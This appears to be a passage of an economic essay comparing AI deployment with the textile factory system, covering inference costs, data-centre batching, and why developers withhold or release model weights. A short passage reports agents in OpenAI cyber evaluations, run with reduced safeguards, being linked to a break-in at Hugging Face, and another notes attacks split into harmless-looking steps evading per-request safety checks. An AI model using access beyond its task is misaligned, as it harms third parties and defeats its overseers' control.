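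Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI restricted GPT-3 partly for commercial reasons. A company that cared only about sales would also keep its weights secret and try to stop distillation, so these protections are poor evidence that a developer wants to prevent harm. Turning away paying customers is better evidence, although a company may do that to protect its reputation.

### Trying the factory on AI

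The factory comparison can be set up in two ways, depending on who takes the worker's place.

| In the textile trade | The user as home worker | The model as worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Materials** | Access to the model | Prompts, data and computing time |
| **Embezzlement** | Copying the model or using it for banned purposes | Using data or machines for something other than the task |
| **Supervision** | The provider checks requests and replies | The developer or user checks the model's work |
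| **Wage** | None, since the user pays the provider | None, though running the model costs money |

If the user is the worker, an open-weight release resembles putting-out and a hosted service resembles a factory, except that the worker pays the owner. A lawyer who asks for a summary pays for it and keeps it, so the provider, unlike a mill owner, doesn't get a product to sell to others. The lawyer is more like the framework knitters who rented machines in someone else's shop, where the owner had little reason to supervise them. Clark's result on fixed capital doesn't carry over easily either. A mill hand who stopped work left an expensive machine idle, but the provider of a shared service can use the same chips for another customer's request.

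An AI provider has less to gain from catching fraudsters than the merchant had from catching bad weavers. A weaver who spoiled the cloth cost the merchant money, but a fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages mainly harms the people who receive them. The fraud hurts the provider only if it leads to a lawsuit, a new regulation or bad publicity. If profit is its only motive, the provider may not look very hard for fraudsters.

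Users can also switch to another provider. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep requests to its most capable models, and the replies, for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by 2 September Anthropic was backing away from the rule after business customers objected. Mill owners also met resistance to discipline, but they could overcome it with higher wages. A provider that wants closer supervision has to offer customers a lower price or a better model, or else back down.

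The comparison with embezzlement fails because a model can be copied. A merchant could allow for stolen yarn by paying lower piece rates. benn, in *This is why we can't have nice things*, observes that a model is a file that anyone could post on the internet. After a leak, the developer would still have the original but could no longer charge much for exclusive access. A small addition to each customer's bill would not cover that loss, because one leak could supply everyone. Theft therefore gives AI developers a stronger reason to keep production on their own premises than it gave textile merchants. Distillation is closer to stealing yarn, since it takes many requests and the developer can charge for each one.

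Hosting also fills the cell that Langlois left empty in his table, the one for dispersed workers who are supervised as they work. The machines had to move into one place, but users of a hosted model stay at home or in their offices, and the provider can examine each request as it arrives.

### The model as the worker

Treating the model as the worker explains supervision better. Langlois describes an employment contract using terms that go back to the economist Herbert Simon. The employer pays a wage for the right to choose an action x from a set Ω, the job description the worker has agreed to. With a hosted model, the user chooses x by writing a prompt, and the developer sets Ω through training and filters. Whoever holds an open-weight model can do both, since retraining can add actions that the developer left out of Ω.

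Mill owners had to pay workers extra to accept factory discipline, which was worth doing only where the machinery was expensive. An AI model does not negotiate over Ω or ask for pay, so its developer pays for computing and monitoring but no extra wage. Clark's explanation of why discipline spread to some trades and not others therefore can't explain why models are run in data centres. Marglin's claim that owners gained at the workers' expense also loses its usual meaning, unless models have interests. Askell and Carlsmith leave that possibility open, and they concede that Claude differs from an employee in its rights, its compensation and the kind of consent it has given.

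A model also differs from a mill hand in that a developer can run many copies of it at once. An overseer had to correct mill hands one by one, but when a developer corrects a model's weights, every copy it runs from them changes. A flaw in the weights also affects every copy.

A model that uses its machines for something other than its task is loosely comparable to a worker who embezzles. OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to cyber evaluations that it was running internally with reduced safeguards, so keeping the agents in-house did not guarantee adequate supervision.

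The comparison holds only for Langlois's point that supervision passed from the cottage master to the factory owner. A person who runs an open-weight model at home is in the cottage master's position. A developer that hosts the model takes over much of that authority, though users still direct the work and check the results. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly argues that users may guide agents run by large platforms, but the developer keeps ultimate control.

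### Cases that are neither open nor fully hosted

An inference host running an open-weight model has many of a developer's usual powers over users. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, therefore treats the developer, the company that deploys the model, the person who fine-tunes it and the end user as four separate roles. If a customer has trained away a model's refusals, the host can still filter the output, keep logs or close the account, because these measures don't depend on the weights. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models and finds that fifteen have a technical basis already in commercial use. But they work only if the deployer cooperates. A host can ignore the rules, and customers can take the same weights to another host.

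When a closed model runs on a customer's own servers, the weights are meant to stay secret, but the developer has no direct way to monitor how the customer uses the model. The developer might encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or issue a licence that expires. Shevlane warns that such protections are less secure than keeping the model in the cloud and that a determined attacker may recover the model. An expiring licence may let the developer end access eventually, but until then the developer has to rely on its contract and the model's training to prevent harmful use.

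Much the same is true of a closed model on a phone, such as one that applies a visual filter to video. The phone's owner has a copy of the model but usually can't inspect it easily. The developer can change the model through a software update, if the phone installs it, but can't see how the model is used unless the app sends data back. A developer that ships a closed model this way gives up the savings of a data centre and the chance to examine every request, so it probably hides the weights to prevent copying or alteration.

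Hosted services also don't always keep records. Under its Zero Data Retention arrangement, OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests or the model's replies after processing them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems for this service check each interaction separately, so they can block a plainly dangerous request but may miss an attack split into many harmless-looking steps. OpenAI was testing automated checks that would look for patterns across stored interactions and send staff only the type and severity of a problem. The content would stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds.

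Anthropic now keeps 30 days of records by default for its strongest models because some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get a temporary exemption, but Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to them. A provider without records can still refuse a request or cut off a customer, but it has less information for deciding when to do so.

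### What the explanations predict

The three explanations for centralized deployment concern different decisions. Running costs bear on where a model runs, while control and revenue bear on whether the developer publishes the weights. Their predictions differ most in three situations:

| | Small model, cheap to run on a laptop | Large open-weight model | Developer that earns from something other than access |
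|---|---|---|---|
| **Control over users** | Developer withholds the weights | No clear prediction | Developer withholds the weights |
| **Running costs** | Users run it locally if they can get it | Most use takes place in data centres | No clear prediction |
| **Revenue** | Developer withholds the weights if it sells access | No clear prediction | Developer releases the weights if this helps its other sales |

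If cost is the main reason for using data centres, it should affect models with public weights as much as those with private weights. Most people who use a large open-weight model should then rent computing time, and move to their own machines as suitable hardware gets cheaper. If most of them ran such models at home while that was still much more expensive than renting, the cost explanation would be doubtful.

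Running costs cannot explain why a developer withholds a model small enough for a laptop, since users would pay those costs themselves if it published the weights. The developer might still want either control or revenue, and the last column of the table distinguishes these motives. For example, a company that sells chips gains when more people run models, whoever made them, so it should publish its weights if it wants revenue and withhold them if it wants control over users. Houldsworth's hand pickers provided a similar test for mill owners.

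The control explanation also covers two different motives. A developer that wants to prevent serious harm should withhold dangerous models but have little objection to releasing weak ones, while one that wants power over its users for its own sake should withhold both. How a developer treats its old models may help to distinguish either motive from a wish for revenue. benn compares a leading model to a big-budget film that makes its money in about a month. If that is roughly right, a company that cares about revenue loses little by publishing an old model that few people still pay for, while a company worried about misuse should keep it private for as long as it remains dangerous.

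## How the cost of running models favours data centres

Running costs are the easiest of the three explanations for centralized deployment to check, because they depend mostly on the speed and price of chips. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When the chip serves one user, moving the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. But once some weights have reached those circuits, the chip can use them for many people's replies before it fetches the next ones. Engineers call requests that share one reading of the weights a batch.

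### One reading for many users

Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB, on a chip that reads 4.8 TB a second from its memory. (Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has this memory speed.) The chip can read the whole model about 69 times a second, so one user gets about 69 tokens a second. If 64 users share every reading, each of them still gets 69, and the chip produces about 4,400. Suppose it rents for $2 an hour:

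| Users in the batch | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 69 | 69 | $8.10 |
| **64** | 69 | 4,400 | $0.13 |

This ideal case leaves out the memory that each conversation needs. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the chip keeps intermediate results in a KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache at 327,680 bytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, or 42 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so once it holds 70 GB of weights it has room for only one conversation of that length. Sixty-four users could have about 3,400 tokens each. To generate each user's next token, the chip also has to read that user's cache, and this work can't be shared among users. When its memory is full, the chip reads 141 GB at each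 step instead of 70, and its total output drops from 4,400 tokens a second to about 2,200, which is still 32 times what it produces when serving one user.

Developers can design models with smaller caches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model needs 70 KB of cache per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

A batch also stops paying off at some size, because the arithmetic eventually takes longer than the reading. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which the two take equally long:

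b* = pC / 2B

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and B is its memory bandwidth. The 2 is there because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. If the chip in the example does about 2,000 trillion operations per second, b* is 208. Another user adds almost nothing to the cost until that point, after which everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. The formula assumes short conversations and a model that uses all its weights for every token.

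Users notice delay before a chip reaches its cheapest operating point. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on one Nvidia H100 chip and varied how often requests arrived:

| Requests a second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04 seconds | $7.60 |
| **10** | 0.05 seconds | $0.79 |
| **25** | 0.11 seconds | $0.37 |
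| **50** | 0.42 seconds | $0.32 |
| **100** | 2.56 seconds | $0.31 |

As the load rises from 1 to 25 requests a second, the cost falls by 95%, while the median wait stays too short for most people to notice. Saving the last few cents adds more than two seconds to users' wait. Patil switched off some common work-saving techniques, so a commercial host's costs are probably lower, but the pattern should be similar. Twenty-five requests a second is more than two million a day. Few customers send that many, but a host can reach that rate by combining requests from many customers.

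### Idle hours

A chip uses less electricity when idle, but its purchase price is the same however much it is used. If that price works out at $24 a day over the chip's life, each hour of use costs $1 when the chip runs all day and $24 when it runs for only one hour a day. Langlois made a similar point about textile machinery.

A host can keep its machines busy by serving customers who work at different times. It can also discount slack hours, as DeepSeek did at night, according to Mishra's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Rising demand also helps keep them busy, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

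Companies with enough traffic can use a machine's full capacity by themselves. In Patil's tests, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B ran on two H100s. At one request a second, a million output tokens cost $15.25, slightly more than the $15.00 that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At five requests a second, the cost was $3.16. Patil puts the break-even point at 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or roughly 130,000 to 170,000 a day. Since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than Mixtral, a fairer comparison would use the price an inference host charges for Mixtral, which would raise the break-even point. Patil also ran these tests in Microsoft's cloud, so a company that passes the break-even point may only be moving from one data centre to another.

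### Models spread over many chips

Many of the strongest models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so even at one byte per weight it needs at least five H200s. Splitting a model speeds up each reply, because every chip reads only its own part, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. If the 70 GB model above has 80 layers and a signal takes a microsecond to pass between neighbouring chips, Erdil's formula for this trade-off gives the fastest replies with thirteen chips, at about 360 tokens a second for each user. That is five times as fast as one chip, but each token takes about two and a half times as much chip time. With more than thirteen chips, the exchanges take so long that replies slow down again.

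DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its developers divided most of the weights into blocks called experts, and the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. This helps a single user, because their machine reads much less for each token. But it makes batching harder, because different users' tokens need different experts, so the machine has to read more of the model for a bigger batch. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that mixture-of-experts models need significantly more users to reach the same economy of scale.

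DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts across many chips, so that each chip reads only the few experts it holds and applies them to tokens from a very large pool of users. According to Mishra, the unit that generated replies for V3 and its sister model R1 spanned 144 chips in 18 machines. The chips send so much data to one another that the network limits their speed. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculate a ceiling of 67 tokens a second per user with ordinary network links, and about 1,200 in theory with a system that connects 72 chips much more tightly. No household could keep such a system busy, but it is also cheaper to run per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that one serves R1 for 8.2 cents per million tokens, compared with 59 cents on H100s, when each user gets 54 tokens a second.

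DeepSeek reported that its own service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion over 24 hours in early 2025. Each eight-chip machine generated about 14,800 tokens a second while each user received 20 to 22, so a machine must have been writing roughly 700 replies at once. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072, or 52 cents per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output. DeepSeek calculated that charging R1's prices for every token would have brought in revenue of $562,027, for a profit of 545% on costs. It earned less because V3 was priced lower than R1, the app and website were free, and prices fell at night.

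The same model can run on a private machine. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000 can run the complete V3 for one user at nearly 20 tokens a second, about the speed that DeepSeek's customers were getting. Assuming that the server lasts four years and ignoring electricity, the costs compare as follows:

| | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's service** | $0.52 |
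| **Private server that never idles** | $4 |
| **Private server used one hour a day** | $95 |

Sharing the weights accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows, and idle time accounts for all of the gap between the last two. Although the ratios are large, the server costs less than $7 a day. Someone who generates 72,000 tokens in that hour would pay DeepSeek about 16 cents for them at R1's price. A law firm with confidential contracts may gladly pay the extra $6.70 a day to keep them in the office.

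DeepSeek released newer figures on 1 December 2026 for V4.1 Flash, which it runs on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The figures cover two hours (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*). A Chinese news report, *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), gives a median wait of 0.28 seconds for the first token, then 138 tokens a second for each reply. An average request contained about 98,000 input tokens, 97% of which the service had already processed and stored. Each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, before costs. Reusing stored input saves a lot, but it does not always depend on having many customers. An agent on someone's own computer also repeatedly sends the same instructions, and the computer can store them.

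### What people can run at home

Many people already own a fast laptop or a gaming PC that they bought for other reasons. Running a small model on it costs them little more than the electricity, however many hours the machine sits idle.

Data-centre chips are good value because many people share them, but for one user a consumer chip can be the better buy. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which argues for running models locally, considers a 70-billion-weight model compressed to 38 GB. An Apple M4 Max with a bandwidth of 400 GB a second produces 10 to 11 tokens a second. An H100 produces about 90 but costs twenty times as much, so the Apple chip gives one user more than twice the speed per dollar. If 64 users with short conversations share the H100, by the same arithmetic it produces more than twenty times as many tokens per dollar as the Apple chip.

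Local models have been catching up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, LG's 32-billion-weight EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% when it came out the previous December. The comparison ends in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

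Forecasts for 2026 and after are less certain. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that in about 18 months one gaming chip with 32 GB of memory will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. Today's strongest open-weight models are much too big for such a chip. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which would take up 500 GB even at half a byte each.

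How often a small model is good enough depends on the task. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than twenty models on about a million questions, roughly half from real chats and half from a set of reasoning problems. The best local model available in 2023 answered 23% successfully. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which fits on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory, answered 71%. The paper's headline figure of 89% counts a question as answered if any local model got it right, so it assumes that someone can always pick the right model in advance.

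Even the 71% probably overstates how much work could leave data centres. A chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The answers weren't compared with those of the strongest closed models. The main test also used single questions, whereas agents, which send most of OpenRouter's tokens, work through long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the rest. If people used local models for their own questions and data centres for their agents, most questions could be answered locally while most tokens were still processed in data centres.

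Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated sending easy questions to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. A program that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59% and energy use by 64%, compared with sending everything to the large model. But they attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models rather than to the local machines, and a data centre could run small models too. The local chips were less energy-efficient. When each chip handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max. Data-centre chips were also 11 to 20 times more efficient when processing 64 questions at once than when processing one.

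Cheaper hardware may not make local models as cheap to run as hosted ones, because hosted models get cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on demanding tests falls by a factor of five to ten a year. If local and hosted costs fall equally fast, hosting stays cheaper by the same percentage, but the saving in money shrinks, so more people can afford to choose for other reasons.

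Privacy is one such reason. Elzer and colleagues cite it, along with control and lower running costs, in favour of self-hosting. Some uses, such as a filter that alters live video frame by frame, can't wait for a distant server. A ship's crew or a field engineer may have no connection. These reasons favour running models locally even when it is more expensive. Running a small model on a phone may also be cheaper than using a data centre.

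### Inference hosts as a test

Inference hosts such as Fireworks have a large and growing business running open-weight models that their customers could run privately. This makes it possible to separate cost from a developer's wish for control. If large models were in data centres only because their developers insisted on it, one would expect most people to run large open-weight models at home.

Customers may also choose a host because few people want to maintain a server, even if it cost no more than an API. The evidence on home use is also poor. Elzer and colleagues cite a count of 152,137 Ollama installations reachable from the internet over 362 days, but such a count excludes properly secured installations, and nobody knows how much work any of the counted ones did. Hosts' sales therefore fit the cost explanation but don't prove it. The calculations for DeepSeek-V3 are stronger evidence,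 since they compare the same model at about the same speed and show a large saving from sharing.

Hosts can achieve these savings with models they did not develop. In May 2025 LMSYS, a research group, used open-source software to run DeepSeek's models on 96 rented H100 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) says that the system nearly matched the throughput DeepSeek had reported. It produced a million output tokens for about 20 cents, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. The 20 cents is a cost under test conditions, while DeepSeek's price also had to cover idle time, staff and profit. Established companies have since run DeepSeek's models on a large scale. One is Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, which uses its own clusters of Nvidia H20 chips, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025).

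Competition among hosts also keeps prices near costs. Erdil compared 2024 prices for Meta's Llama 3 models with the cost of renting the chips and found that hosts appeared to charge less than twice that cost.

A developer may still have a head start. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, software for AMD's chips ran the model badly for the first few days, and SemiAnalysis reports that engineers had made it run more than 100 times faster by day 26. DeepSeek has chosen to narrow this kind of advantage. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, hoping to help other teams deploy models on Chinese chips.

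The savings from sharing also run out well before one company serves everyone. LMSYS needed 96 chips, which would rent for about $4,600 a day at $2 an hour each. That is far too much for a household but within reach of many companies. A DeepSeek unit of 144 chips would write about 12,000 replies at once, and a popular model has enough users to fill many such units. Once a host has filled one, additional customers lower its cost per token much less. Dozens of hosts can therefore run the same model economically, and a developer has no reason on cost grounds to be the only one.

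Costs explain quite well why large models run in data centres. They explain less well why small models do, since many people could run those on computers they already own, and they don't explain why only some developers give other companies their weights. Nor does a host have to monitor its customers to keep costs low. Landes argued that factories succeeded because of their machines rather than the wish to supervise workers. His argument fits AI data centres better than it fitted the mills, because a chip can process a batch of 64 requests just as cheaply when nobody looks at them.

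## Why developers withhold or release weights

When OpenAI began offering its GPT-3 language model through an API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organizations except large companies could have used the weights, because models of this size took so much money and expertise to run. And since nobody could predict how people would use the model, "it feels inherently safer" to offer access that the company can adjust later.

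The cost of running GPT-3 was a good reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. Small firms would have bought access, and large ones would have chosen between OpenAI's service and their own machines. OpenAI (2024) explained its decision again in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked for views on open weights. It quoted its earlier statements about revenue and misuse but left out the one about cost.

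### OpenAI before and after GPT-3

A year before GPT-3, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people might use the model to write phishing emails. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and watched for misuse after each. It saw no significant misuse and then released the full weights. With GPT-3, it instead gave access only to approved customers, and staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking who the end users were, how open-ended the application was, and how its maker planned to deal with misuse.

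It is hard to tell why OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3, because the model was both much more capable than GPT-2, which made misuse more worrying, and OpenAI's first product, which made the weights worth money. Giansiracusa (2022, *In the Name of Openness*) doubts that the API did much to prevent misuse, because customers could use it to produce misinformation at a penny per 10,000 words. OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the model, but it would then face the same hard decisions as a social network that moderates posts.

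Giansiracusa also reports that OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusive access to the network itself. A company worried about misuse might well trust Microsoft with the weights, but concern about misuse doesn't explain why no other reputable company could have them. A commercial motive makes more sense, since a buyer will pay more for a model its competitors can't get.

OpenAI's later open releases also don't show whether it withholds weights to protect revenue or to prevent misuse. It published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and in 2025 of its gpt-oss language models, but it kept its flagship models behind APIs. Either motive would explain this pattern, because the models OpenAI doesn't mainly sell are largely the ones that are least dangerous to release.

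OpenAI's 2024 comment is better evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user can often remove the safeguards from a published model, but thought this mattered little for the time being because even its most capable models were not rated especially risky. It kept those models private anyway. In its defence, OpenAI could not be certain of its ratings or take back a release. It had also worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-4, which would not have been possible if the hackers had run their own copies. Still, a company that withholds a model it considers low-risk probably has reasons besides safety.

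### Three motives and how to tell them apart

Companies have an incentive to stress safety to regulators and revenue to investors, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives. How they act when their possible motives conflict is more useful evidence.

One motive for withholding weights is to earn money from access, and another is to prevent misuse. A third is to protect know-how. Fortune (2025) reports that most leading labs keep their models private because rivals could otherwise copy or fine-tune their core technology, or turn it into a cheap commodity. The three motives lead to different decisions in some situations:

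| | Old model that earns little | Rival publishes an equally capable model | Paying customer with harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earning from access** | Publish, unless it would compete with newer models | Withhold as long as people still pay | Keep the customer, unless a scandal is likely |
| **Protecting know-how** | Withhold while newer models use the same methods | Publish if the rival's model reveals the same methods | No clear prediction |
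| **Preventing misuse** | Withhold while it is still dangerous | Little reason left to withhold | Turn the customer away |

Rivals have now released open-weight models that match the leading companies' previous generation. Amazon (2026) tested models on software tasks that it keeps out of training data. Two open-weight models, Amazon's own Ergo (65.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.6), scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8). OpenAI and Anthropic still withhold the weights of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

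Anyone can already download a model with that level of coding ability, so keeping GPT-5.5 private prevents little coding-related misuse. Coding scores are a poor guide to other dangers, such as help with weapons, and OpenAI would have to pay for new safety work before releasing an old model. But fear of misuse does not very convincingly explain why a whole previous generation stays closed. Protecting revenue and know-how is a better explanation, because a free GPT-5.5 could draw customers away from newer models and might help rivals work out how OpenAI builds them.

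### Meta before and after it sold access

Meta has changed its policy twice. In May 2022 it released OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, along with the training code and the team's logbook, but it gave the weights only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. In February 2023 it began publishing the Llama models, which became its best-known open-weight family.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers, because Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could give away a model and hope to benefit from other people's improvements.

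Meta then began spending far more on AI. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes how critics panned Llama 4 in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new AI lab. In April 2026, Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, but withheld its weights. People could use the model in Meta's products, and a few partners got an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

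According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), Meta had started to favour proprietary models that it could charge for. It now sells image generation through its own API at a cent per image. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power.

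That essay came out in August 2026, when Meta partly reversed course. Zuckerberg argued against concentrating AI in a few institutions, and Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the company would not say whether it would release the weights of the next version.

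In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). A few days earlier, Meta had launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model.

These changes fit a revenue motive well. Meta published its main models while it earned nothing from access to them, and withheld its best ones once it planned to charge. However, the Muse models were also closer to the frontier than Llama 4, which gave Meta more reason to worry about misuse.

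Meta does seem to have worried about misuse. It gave Muse Spark Open the extra training because other people would run it without Meta's guardrails. Lambert estimates that this lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* had approved the original model for use in the Meta AI assistant based on several layers of protection, and a hosted service can have layers that a downloaded model lacks. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta's independent directors will have authority over the safety criteria for future releases. But fear of misuse alone would not have led Meta to start charging for access.

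Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness would set Meta apart from them and give it a political argument for public support. A company that is behind can't charge as much for access, so it gives up less revenue by publishing its weights.

### Free weights and paid hosting

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon says its customers see open weights as a way to control the AI they use, because they can keep the model on their own machines or adapt it to their data. Mzekandaba adds that they particularly wanted such a model from an American provider (*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, 2026). The customers' demand for control led Amazon to publish the weights.

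Amazon can afford to meet that demand because it sells computing. Few customers own machines that could run Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The rest can pay Amazon to run it, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Amazon also tuned the model for its own chips. Its cloud service offers Claude and GPT models too, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes a senior vice-president who plans to tune other models for Amazon's newest chip. Amazon therefore earns money from whichever model a customer runs in its cloud.

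The licence terms protect that business from rival cloud companies. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that anyone may run, alter and share Ergo without paying a licence fee, subject to conditions. But a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer the model as a service if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A large law firm can run Ergo for its own lawyers without such an agreement.

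Meta set a similar limit for Muse Spark Open at $20 million a month, twelve times as high. Lambert reports that other prominent open-weight developers have such clauses too, and use them to get a share of what hosts earn. Amazon and Meta leave small users alone and bargain with the large ones, who are easier to find and have more money. Arkwright's partners did the opposite when they licensed the water frame only in large units.

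Meta also makes users accept a policy on permitted uses, as Amazon does with Ergo. Neither company can see what people do on their own machines, which limits how well these policies can prevent misuse. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The licences probably help revenue more than safety, because contracts with large hosts are easier to enforce.

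Moonshot AI has tried a milder condition for Kimi, asking companies to display the model's name in their products, though almost nobody complies with such rules. Moonshot sells access to its own models while also letting others run them. This makes sense if it expects publicity or payments from hosts to be worth more than the customers it loses, but is hard to explain if it wanted to be the only seller.

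DeepSeek has given away even more, including serving code it published to help teams using Chinese chips. This openness helps competitors undercut its prices, as LMSYS's test on rented chips suggested. A company would not have done this if it wanted to protect its know-how or exclude rival hosts, or if its main concern was misuse.

DeepSeek's gains from releasing weights are less clear. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI named brand, recruiting and a community of outside developers as reasons companies release weights, and all three could apply to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may also reach customers who would never send their data to a company in China but will use its model on an American host.

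Mistral, a French company that also sells access to its models, announced Large 4 in mid-October 2026 and published the weights later that month. The delay was too short for Mistral to earn much from exclusive access. Lambert ranks the model well behind the best closed ones, so Mistral, like Meta, may have had little to lose by releasing the weights. Mistral competes with Chinese models that customers can download, and many customers would probably have ignored a closed model of the same quality.

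Most developers that publish their best models are behind the leaders. This fits the revenue motive, because the company with the best model can charge the most for access. It also fits fear of misuse, since the best model is probably the most dangerous. If DeepSeek or Moonshot took the lead, their choices would help distinguish the two explanations. If they have been publishing because they were behind, they should start to withhold their best models even if they don't become more worried about misuse.

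### Distillation as embezzlement

Keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, because others can distill a hosted model through the same API that ordinary customers use.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using distillation. The US government has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use the method to extract technical features of American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). American developers therefore have the government's support in a dispute that their own account rules may not settle.

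Merchants could lower piece rates to cover the yarn they expected to lose. A rival that trains a model on an AI developer's output pays for every token, but only at the ordinary price. At the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a billion tokens of training text would cost the rival $15,000. If the resulting model took a few large customers away, that fee would not come close to covering the loss. Anthropic could raise its prices, but that would also drive away honest customers, whose requests may look much the same as the rival's. It makes more sense to limit requests and close suspicious accounts.

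Zuckerberg wants American policymakers to be more lenient about distillation. He thinks it is important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you ...", and he expects the United States to fall behind if it restricts the practice. On this view, complaints about distillation mainly protect the companies already ahead.

Meta defends distillation in principle, and Zuckerberg has a commercial interest of his own in doing so, because a company that is catching up gains from a rule that lets it learn from the leaders. Meta needed nobody's permission to train Muse Glimmer by distillation, because it used its own Muse Spark. But it attaches conditions when others might distill a Meta model. Its licence for Muse Spark Open covers the model's outputs, and Lambert finds it unclear whether people can safely train other models on them.

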